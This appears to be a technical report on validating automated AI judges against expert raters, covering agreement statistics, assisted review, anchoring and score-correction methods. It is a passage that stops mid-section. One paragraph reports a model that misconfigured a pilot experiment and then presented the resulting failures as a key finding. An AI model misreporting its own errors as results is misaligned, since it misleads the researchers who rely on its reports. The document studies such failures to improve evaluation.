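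Noise in the experts' verdicts also makes the gap look smaller. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, nobody records a tie, and all mistakes are independent. If experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time, so the real gap is about eight points rather than five. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. Running the grader three times would help much less if it repeated its mistakes. These figures are illustrative, since some disagreements between professionals are about taste and have no right answer.

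The grader's average agreement with the experts also hides differences between models. Agreement was lower for OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own responses. An evaluator comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's would need the grader to be reliable on the stronger models' work.

High agreement can also be easy to get when one side usually wins. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a program that always chose the professional, without opening the files, could agree with the experts in up to 87.5% of those comparisons. This is why agreement was highest for the weakest models.

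The calculation left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. It had no internet access, for example, and could run only Python code. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and do not regard the grader as a full substitute for it.

### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

GDPval's experts chose the better of two pieces of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead tested whether a model's work was good enough to use. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

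Epoch AI graded the results by hand, using the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria in October. Epoch tested their successors in the next round, in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

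Epoch AI's own benchmark index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, does not show that difference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record at the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

| Model | Benchmark index | Criteria met, graded by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
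| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

One likely reason for the difference is that benchmarks tend to use tasks whose answers are easy to check, whereas employees also have to decide what matters. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automated check for whether the report stated a finding would have passed the report, but a researcher reading it could see that the finding came from an error in the set-up.

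The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap would then be a little over two standard errors, which is decent evidence that one model is better at this work but gives only a rough estimate of how much better. One organisation's standards may also favour the kind of output one model tends to produce.

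A score of 82% does not mean that a model can do 82% of the job. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Hong and colleagues had already pointed out that the criteria a model meets may be the easier ones, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or returned all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

Other evaluators measure acceptance directly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional, and the headline figure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. A deliverable that meets most of a client's requirements gets no credit if it is worse than the professional's.

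### Reviewing with the judge's verdict in view

Independent review takes so long that evaluators often use assisted review, in which reviewers start from the judge's work. The reviewer may see the judge's score, a written critique, or highlights on passages the judge flagged as possible errors. A score alone gives the reviewer nothing to check. A critique makes specific claims that the reviewer can check, but it can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Highlights reduce the time spent searching for errors, but may draw attention away from mistakes in the rest of the text.

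The order in which reviewers form an opinion and see the automated judge's verdict affects both how long the review takes and whether their labels are independent. In a judge-first design, the reviewer sees the judge's verdict before forming an opinion, which can save a lot of time. In a human-first design, the reviewer records a verdict, then sees the judge's and may revise. This saves no time on the initial reading, but it gives the evaluator two labels. The original is independent of the judge, and the revised one may be more accurate because the judge's verdict can reveal something the reviewer missed.

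In a judge-first design, reviewers may anchor on the judge's verdict, keeping their own assessment close to the one they have already seen. A reviewer who would have given an essay 8 out of 10 might give it 7 after seeing the judge's 5. In more extreme cases, reviewers rubber-stamp the verdict, approving it without really examining the output. This is a natural response to a long queue of verdicts that are mostly right.

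Both make the judge look better than it is. Take the earlier example of a judge that passes 86% of outputs when only 80% are sound. Its verdicts also happen to be correct on 86% of outputs. Suppose the experts would label everything correctly on their own, but accept half of the judge's verdicts without reading the outputs. They will agree with the judge on 93% of outputs, and its bias will appear to be 3 points when it is 6. An evaluator who uses these labels to correct the judge's average will get 83% instead of 80%, and collecting more of these labels won't fix the error. If the experts accept every verdict, the judge will appear perfect.

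Labels from reviewers who see the automated judge's verdict first may still be good if the judge is accurate and the reviewers catch many of its mistakes, but the labels alone are not enough to establish whether both conditions hold.

AI advice can keep influencing people's judgments after they stop receiving it. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images of light and dark cells in a medical-themed exercise, some of them with advice from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type of image. People with the advice made more errors on that type and almost none on the others, so the task itself was easy. When they went on to classify images without the AI, they kept making its errors. The participants were not experts, and specialists might resist bad advice better. Still, evaluators who need independent labels would be wise to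 choose reviewers who have not recently worked with the automated judge.

A warning helps somewhat. In a later experiment of the same kind, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of people warned about possible AI errors reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others. People who made more errors by accepting the biased advice also tended to rate it as more helpful. Evaluators therefore can't rely on reviewers' opinions of assisted review to judge whether it works.

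### The effect of an AI label

Reviewers may also respond differently to a verdict simply because it comes from AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. Half of the teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and the others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

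The researchers randomly assigned teachers to read that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Because the mark and the student's work were the same under both labels, any difference between the groups must come from the label or from chance.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from AI. That is a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the distance by 22%, based on a regression that estimates the difference at 0.30 points. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

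The label seems to have had a smaller effect than the suggested mark itself. Even when teachers thought a colleague had suggested the harsh mark, their marks were on average almost half as far from the fair mark as the suggestion was. Goulas and colleagues interpret the clustering of the marks as strong anchoring. However, every teacher saw a suggested mark, so some of the distance from the fair mark may come from ordinary disagreement about how to mark the exercise.

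The teachers left more of the AI grader's harsh marks in place than the human grader's, even though they rated the AI well below the human on qualities such as ability and fairness. Goulas and colleagues calculate that differences in perceived ability and responsibility explain over half of the effect. The evidence about these perceptions is weaker, because the teachers reported them after choosing a mark and may have been justifying their choice. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers, who are probably also the most likely to volunteer for assisted review.

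The teachers were marking an invented case, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. They might have taken more care over a real student. But real reviewers have hundreds of outputs to get through and no list of which answers are correct. Hiding the source of a suggested score would remove the effect of the label, but the score would still anchor reviewers unless it was hidden too.

### When assistance helps

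People also miss errors when working alone, so an assisted review can be better than an independent one even if it inherits some of the judge's mistakes. An early study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), compared critiques of computer code by paid human reviewers with those by CriticGPT, a set of OpenAI models trained on human feedback. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than the paid reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

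The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the people were useful mainly for rejecting false alarms. Assisted review suits this job because a critique that identifies a line as faulty gives the reviewer something definite to check. The critique does not help the reviewer find bugs that the critic missed.

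Translation evaluators have used highlights in a similar way. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a program marked suspected errors, then human annotators corrected the marks and scored the translation. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, with annotations of similar quality. Part of such a drop can come from the program adding more marks, so time per translation is a better measure of the work saved. Annotators who start from the same marks will also tend to agree with each other more, whether or not the marks are right.

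Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments across many kinds of work that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

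This finding is discouraging for assisted review, because reviewing an output is mostly a decision. A person who can't tell which of the AI's verdicts are wrong will overrule some of the right ones. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI, which often gave a prediction with little explanation. The average also includes many poor designs, and a team that tests its own procedure may find that the procedure does better than the average.

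In newer studies, the benefits of AI assistance are still uneven. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, asked teams to assess whether published social science results were reproducible. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, but no better than teams working without AI. Assistance might still be worth having if it saved time, but on this evidence it did not improve the assessments.

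In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that online fact-checkers gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. This is especially harmful when the AI is confidently wrong, because those errors most need a careful human reader.

Asking reviewers to engage with the AI's reasons may help. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), a field experiment on screening innovation proposals, used mouse movements to measure how closely screeners examined the AI's recommendations. When the AI marked a proposal as failing an objective criterion, screeners who engaged more deeply with this advice overruled it more often, especially if the AI had given a written rationale. Experts and non-experts behaved similarly. But overruling the AI helps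 only when the AI is wrong, and screeners who already disagreed with it may have looked longer to find a reason.

Evaluators can measure how often their own reviewers correct wrong verdicts by attaching some to outputs that independent experts have already labelled and mixing these into the normal queue. If reviewers correct 26 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. The planted errors need to resemble the judge's real ones, because reviewers will catch an absurd verdict more easily than a plausible one.

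## How to measure agreement and disagreement

The simplest measure of agreement between a judge and an expert is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which their verdicts match. If one verdict is much more common than the other, percent agreement can be high even for a judge that never looks at the outputs. Evaluators can correct for this, but the right correction depends on the kind of verdict and how they want to use the judge.

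### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a judge and an expert each pass or fail 1,000 outputs. The table shows possible results for two batches, one where the expert fails few outputs and one where the expert fails half.

| | Few failures | Many failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 850 | 450 |
| Both fail | 50 | 450 |
| Judge passes, expert fails | 50 | 50 |
| Judge fails, expert passes | 50 | 50 |
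| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Expert's failures that the judge catches | 50 of 100 | 450 of 500 |

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. In the batch with few failures, each rater passes 90% of outputs. By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so *p*ₑ is 82% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the batch with many failures, *p*ₑ is only 50%, and kappa is 0.80.

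The difference matters because the judge in the first batch misses half the outputs the expert would reject. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 automated judges. They complain that developers usually validate judges by exact-match agreement, which overstates how well a judge can tell outputs apart.

Kappa is also less precise than percent agreement. With 1,000 outputs, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.55. With 100 outputs, it would run from about 0.12 to 0.77, which is too wide to tell a poor judge from a good one.

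### When kappa is hard to interpret

Kappa depends on how common failures are, even if the judge's behaviour stays the same. The judge from the batch with many failures catches 90% of bad outputs and passes 90% of good ones. If the expert fails only 10% of the next batch, the judge will still agree with the expert 90% of the time, but kappa will fall from 0.80 to 0.59.

Two error rates are therefore worth reporting for pass/fail verdicts: the share of outputs failed by the expert that the judge passes, and the share of outputs passed by the expert that the judge fails. These are 50% and 5.6% in the batch with few failures, and both are 10% in the other. They carry over to a new batch better than kappa does, provided the new failures are about as hard to spot.

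In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to people in crisis, clinicians gave the same verdict on 92.8% of the criteria about disclaimers, but kappa was only 0.274. Kappa was low because replies met these criteria only about 5% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 90%. *DistressBench* argues that kappa is misleading here, since the clinicians agreed on disclaimers more than on anything else.

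Whether the 92.8% agreement is misleading depends on how the labels are used. If each clinician marks 5% of these criteria as met, that figure implies that when one clinician marks a criterion as met, another agrees only about 30% of the time. The clinicians' labels are good enough to show that disclaimers are rare, but a single clinician's label doesn't reliably identify the replies that contain them.

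Gwet's AC1 is an alternative for lopsided verdicts like these. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. In the batch with few failures, this gives chance agreement of 18%, compared with 82% under kappa, and an AC1 of 0.88. AC1 is a reasonable summary of how consistently two raters apply a criterion that nearly every output meets, but it would be a bad way to approve a safety check, because the judge in this batch misses half the failures despite an AC1 of 0.88.

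### Scores on a scale and more than two raters

On a five-point scale, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance).

Weighted kappa suits ordered scores because it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In the linear version the penalty is the size of the gap between two scores, so a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The quadratic version squares the gap, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much. Evaluators should choose the weights before they see the results, because the choice can change the kappa value a lot.

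In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated a university policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Fleiss' kappa, an unweighted measure of agreement for more than two raters, was lower than a measure that accounted for the order of the scores. On correctness, the raters often split between 1 and 2, which Fleiss' kappa treats the same as a split between 0 and 2.

The other measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with categories or scores, and with missing labels, so it is a good default when each expert labels only some of the outputs. With two raters and no missing labels, alpha is nearly the same as kappa, and it is again 0.44 for the batch with few failures.

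The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between outputs, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. It also shows how much evaluators gain by averaging several raters. If the figure for a single rater is *r*, the figure for the average of *k* raters is

*r*ₖ = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), three trained raters scored the same 60 one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts. The intraclass correlation for accuracy was 0.545 for one rater and 0.78 for the average of three. An evaluator who plans to use one expert per output should report the single-rater figure.

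### Correlation, offsets and rankings

Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so adding a constant to all of one rater's scores leaves it unchanged. Suppose an expert scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although they never give the same score. If the pass mark is 3, the expert passes two answers and the judge passes three. The intraclass correlation has a "consistency" version, which also ignores a constant difference, and an "absolute agreement" version, which is lowered by it. Here the two versions are 1 and 0.77, so a report needs to state which one it used.

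In a study by Han and colleagues, human raters gave five models average scores between 3.48 and 4.05 out of 5, while the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave them between 4.14 and 4.94. The judge scored every model higher than the raters did, by 0.91 points on average. The rank correlation between the judge and the raters was 0.60, which could easily be due to chance with only five models. However, both ranked the same two models lowest. Han and colleagues suggest using such a judge to eliminate weak models and people to choose among the rest.

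A judge that often misjudges single outputs can still rank systems correctly. Suppose 80% of system A's outputs and 70% of system B's are sound, and a judge has a 60% chance of judging any given output correctly. It will pass about 56% of A's outputs and 54% of B's. With 10,000 outputs from each system, it will rank A higher more than 99% of the time.

A judge can also be right about most individual outputs and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose 80% of system A's outputs are sound and 78% of system B's. A judge that wrongly fails 4% of A's outputs and wrongly passes 4% of B's is correct on 96% of outputs, but it will report 76% for A and 82% for B. Evaluators should therefore test a judge on the decision they intend to make with it. For a leaderboard, that means comparing its ranking of systems with an expert ranking, which requires labels for many systems. For filtering individual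 outputs, it means checking the judge's rates of false passes and false failures.

### Expert agreement as the yardstick

Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", but such labels are arbitrary. A better yardstick is how well experts agree with one another on the same task. GDPval's grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, which looks better given that the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and the human label on whether an answer was valid, and kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of human experts.

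The comparison has to be like for like, though. In that study, as in many others, the judge's figure measures its agreement with the experts' combined label, whereas the experts' figure measures their agreement with each other. A combined label contains less noise than a single expert's, which raises the judge's figure. Suppose three experts and a judge are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Any two of the experts will agree on 68% of outputs, while the judge will agree with the majority of the three on about 74%, even though it is no more accurate than any of them.

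The effect can be large where experts disagree a lot. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts rated how far replies endorsed the user's view, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.40. Two automated judges scored 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. The paper warns against concluding that the judges were better than the experts.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by also comparing each expert with the combined label, ideally one that excludes that expert's own verdict. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) estimated a human upper bound by comparing single raters with the combined label on some of their 20 datasets. GPT-4o almost reached it on one set of summaries, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.74, but scored 0.05 against 0.58 on a set of chat replies. Newer models may do better, but the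 gap between datasets is a good reason not to assume that a judge validated on one task will work on another.

Measured agreement also depends on how evaluators combine the experts' labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies. In one of them, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. When experts are split, almost any verdict will match at least one of them.

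Measuring agreement among automated judges is not a substitute for measuring their agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the yardstick into a yes-or-no test. The idea is to remove one person from a panel and see whether the judge matches the remaining members about as well as that person did. It works like this:

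1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 outputs, and the judge labels them too.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person. For each output, the evaluator calculates how closely the judge matches the remaining people, and how closely the person left out matches them. For categories, this is the share of the others who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it depends on the size of the differences.
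3. The evaluator counts how often the judge does at least as well as the person (ρ_judge) and how often the person does at least as well as the judge (ρ_person). Ties count for both.
4. A paired *t*-test checks whether ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
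5. The evaluator repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts label 100 outputs and the evaluator leaves out the first expert. The judge matches the other two experts better on 15 outputs, the first expert matches them better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85. The judge would lose to this expert with ε = 0, but with ε = 0.2 it only has to beat 0.65, which it does with a *p*-value below 0.01. It therefore wins against this expert and needs to win against one more.

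Because of the allowance ε, a judge can pass against experts while being somewhat worse than they are. Someone who needs a judge as good as an expert should choose a smaller ε and collect more labels. Calderon and colleagues found that with ε = 0.1 a judge typically needed 100 to 150 outputs to pass.

The study tried six language models as judges on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed the test with at least one of the prompts tried. No model passed on the tenth, a set of comparisons from MT-Bench, the chatbot questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape. Failing the test does not prove that a judge is worse than a person, because a lot of disagreement among the people makes the comparison noisy, and even a good judge may then fail.

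The test is awkward for large projects because the same people must label every output. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement has risen by less than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and the alpha with the judge included must stay above 0.56.

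Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 35% of the 201 pairings. The share rises to 47% if a judge passes when any of up to five prompting methods succeeds, but several attempts on the same data give it more chances to pass by luck. About 100 outputs were often enough. They checked the test itself on one set of images with known correct labels, where it passed 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

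They recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Below about 0.1, a judge that answers at random can start to pass, because replacing one noisy label with another makes little difference. In either version, passing means the judge is an acceptable replacement for one more person from the same panel. If the panel consists of crowdworkers, the test doesn't measure how the judge compares with experts.

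### When more than one verdict is defensible

These methods mostly assume that each output has one right label, but a comment can be toxic on one reasonable reading and merely rude on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and shows that it can lead evaluators to choose the wrong automated judge.

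Agreement rates can mislead when raters have to pick one answer for ambiguous items. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 60 are clear-cut and 40 could reasonably count as either toxic or not. The experts call all 40 ambiguous comments "not toxic". Judge A does the same but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong. Judge B gets every clear case right but calls the 40 ambiguous comments "toxic". Judge A agrees with the experts on 90% of comments and judge B on only 60%, so an evaluator would choose judge A, even though only judge A made any clear errors.

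The solution is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call these answers a response set. The evaluator then compares the judge with the share of raters who accept each answer. The better judge can still depend on the use. A website needs judge B if its policy is to remove anything a reasonable person might find toxic, but judge B may be far too strict for a website that removes only clear cases.

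An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested this with five language models on a large collection of online comments. The usual method, agreement with the majority label, selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Under one set of assumptions, Claude matched the human raters' decisions about which comments to allow in 55% of cases, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, the best judge.

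That figure assumes that 30% of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. The 30% is a guess, because the original raters never gave response sets. If the true share was 20% or less, the usual method did choose the best judge. An evaluator can estimate the share by asking raters for response sets on a small sample.

In the same paper's simulations, collecting three ratings per output instead of one helped more than changing the agreement statistic. Adding a "maybe" option, which let raters express uncertainty, made one rating about as useful as three without it.

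### Sorting disagreements

An evaluator can't learn what to fix from an agreement statistic. To find out, someone has to read the outputs on which the judge and the expert disagreed, or a random sample of them, preferably without knowing which verdict was the expert's. Most disagreements fall into one of four groups.

| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | Other experts side with the expert and can point to the reason in the output | Change the instructions, supply missing information or try another judge |
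| Expert error | The expert changes the label on a second look | Correct the label and check for haste or missing expertise |
| Unclear criterion | Experts also disagree, because they read the wording differently | Rewrite the criterion and relabel |
| Legitimate difference | Experts read the wording the same way and still disagree after discussion | Keep both verdicts and report the split |

In one case that Han and colleagues examined, an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The automated judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the interpretation added information the speaker had not explicitly stated. The judge followed a definition of faithfulness that discouraged unsupported additions, while the human raters used a rubric about the speaker's intended meaning.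 The disagreement comes mainly from the criteria, so a more capable judge with the same definition might also give a low score.

In the other case, the excerpt included "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker described extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this a 5 for faithfulness, while the human raters gave it an average of 2.22. This looks like a clear error by the judge.

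When an automated judge disagrees with an expert, running the judge again on the same output can help before blaming the criterion or the expert. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that automated judges are inconsistent across repeated runs. If the verdict changes, the original disagreement may have been noise.

The direction of disagreements can also show whether one judge is more lenient than the other. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two automated judges on whether research reports met a list of criteria. In 452 of their 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Random mistakes would split about evenly, so most of this gap comes from Gemini being more lenient. A developer could try to reduce the gap by stating more precisely what counts as meeting a criterion.

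Correcting expert errors biases measured agreement upward if evaluators recheck only the disagreements. Each corrected label turns a disagreement into an agreement, while errors that the judge and expert share go undetected. Evaluators should also report the agreement rate from before the corrections, and recheck some of the outputs on which the two agreed.

### Reporting by criterion

An automated judge can agree well with people overall but poorly on some criteria, so agreement should be measured for each criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) studied replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

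Pooling all the criteria before calculating kappa can also inflate the result, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) points out. If almost every output does well on one criterion and badly on another, raters will agree on that contrast even if they disagree about which outputs are better.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of agreement. Three communication experts and three language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They rated 21 dimensions from four sets of questions, some existing and some new. Weighted kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across dimensions, with a median of 0.60. The median between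 pairs of experts was 0.58, though Gemini had the advantage of being compared with a combined rating rather than a single expert's.

| Dimension | Typical pair of experts | Judge and experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

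Experts agreed well with one another, and the judge agreed well with them, when the evidence was visible in the text, as with questions or advice. Experts agreed less on whether the supporter had demonstrated understanding, so the first thing to improve is that criterion. On dismissing emotions, the experts agreed moderately well with one another, but the judge hardly agreed with them. A company that used this judge to check a support chatbot would get a respectable overall figure but could still miss replies that dismiss people's feelings.

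Kumar and colleagues preferred kappa to F1 because F1 either requires a yes/no verdict or treats each point on the scale as a separate category. When they compared one expert with crowdworkers on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 out of 100 depending on where they split the seven-point scale into yes and no.

Crowdworkers' ratings matched what the people who had asked for support said they felt more closely than the experts' ratings did on six of the nine dimensions with such data (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the crowdworkers' ratings and the support seekers' own, but the experts' ratings were still a weak guide to how supported people said they felt.

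### Same score, different reasons

Two raters can also agree on a score for different reasons. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined how scores for summaries on four criteria rose and fell together. Two automated judges separated the criteria about as sharply as experts did, but differed from the experts in which criteria moved together. According to the paper, these patterns do not show which criteria a judge distinguishes internally.

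In *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), two cybersecurity experts and two language models rated 71 short technical explanations using the same rubric and gave written reasons for their ratings. Cotoranu measured how similar the reasons were in meaning and how much their information content differed. The experts' reasons varied more than the language models' did, even when the experts had given the same rating.

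The study had only two experts, so it can't show how common this is, and some of the models' similarity may come from a shared writing style. But it matters to anyone who wants to use a judge's reasons as well as its scores. An expert might give an explanation 3 out of 5 because it omits a security risk, while a judge might give it 3 because it is too long. A developer who followed the judge's reason would shorten the explanation and still omit the risk.

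## Estimating quality from a few expert labels and many automated scores

Agreement statistics help an evaluator decide whether an automated judge can replace an expert. Often, though, the evaluator only wants to know a system's average quality, such as the share of its outputs that are sound, and can use both the judge and experts to estimate it. The judge scores every output, experts label a random sample, and a formula combines the scores and labels.

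Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that evaluators often collect expert labels to check how closely an automated judge agrees with experts, then discard the labels and report only the judge's scores. Evaluators could also use those labels to correct the judge's scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has produced 2,000 outputs and the judge has passed or failed each one. Experts have labelled 100 of them, chosen at random. The judge passed 80% of the other 1,900. The table shows both verdicts for the 100 that experts labelled.

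| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The judge's scores give an estimated pass rate of 80%, with a 95% margin of error of ±1.8 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the judge passed 82% of the labelled outputs while the experts passed 75%. The experts' labels give an estimate of 75% without this bias, but with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or ±8.5 points.

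### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The older of the two main corrections comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published a way in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Correcting an automated judge's scores this way requires two rates. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 72/75 = 96%. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 15/25 = 60%.

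If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge's pass rate *p* consists of the good outputs it passes and the bad ones it lets through:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.96 − 1) = 71.4%.

The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Here it is 0.56, and dividing by it makes errors in the other figures nearly twice as large. The specificity is especially uncertain because it comes from only 25 bad outputs. If the judge had marked 13 of them as failing instead of 15, the estimate would have been 66.7%.

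With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a 95% margin of about 11 points. That is wider than the margin from the expert labels alone, so using the 1,900 extra scores this way makes the estimate less precise.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's error rates. It starts from the experts' average and adjusts it:

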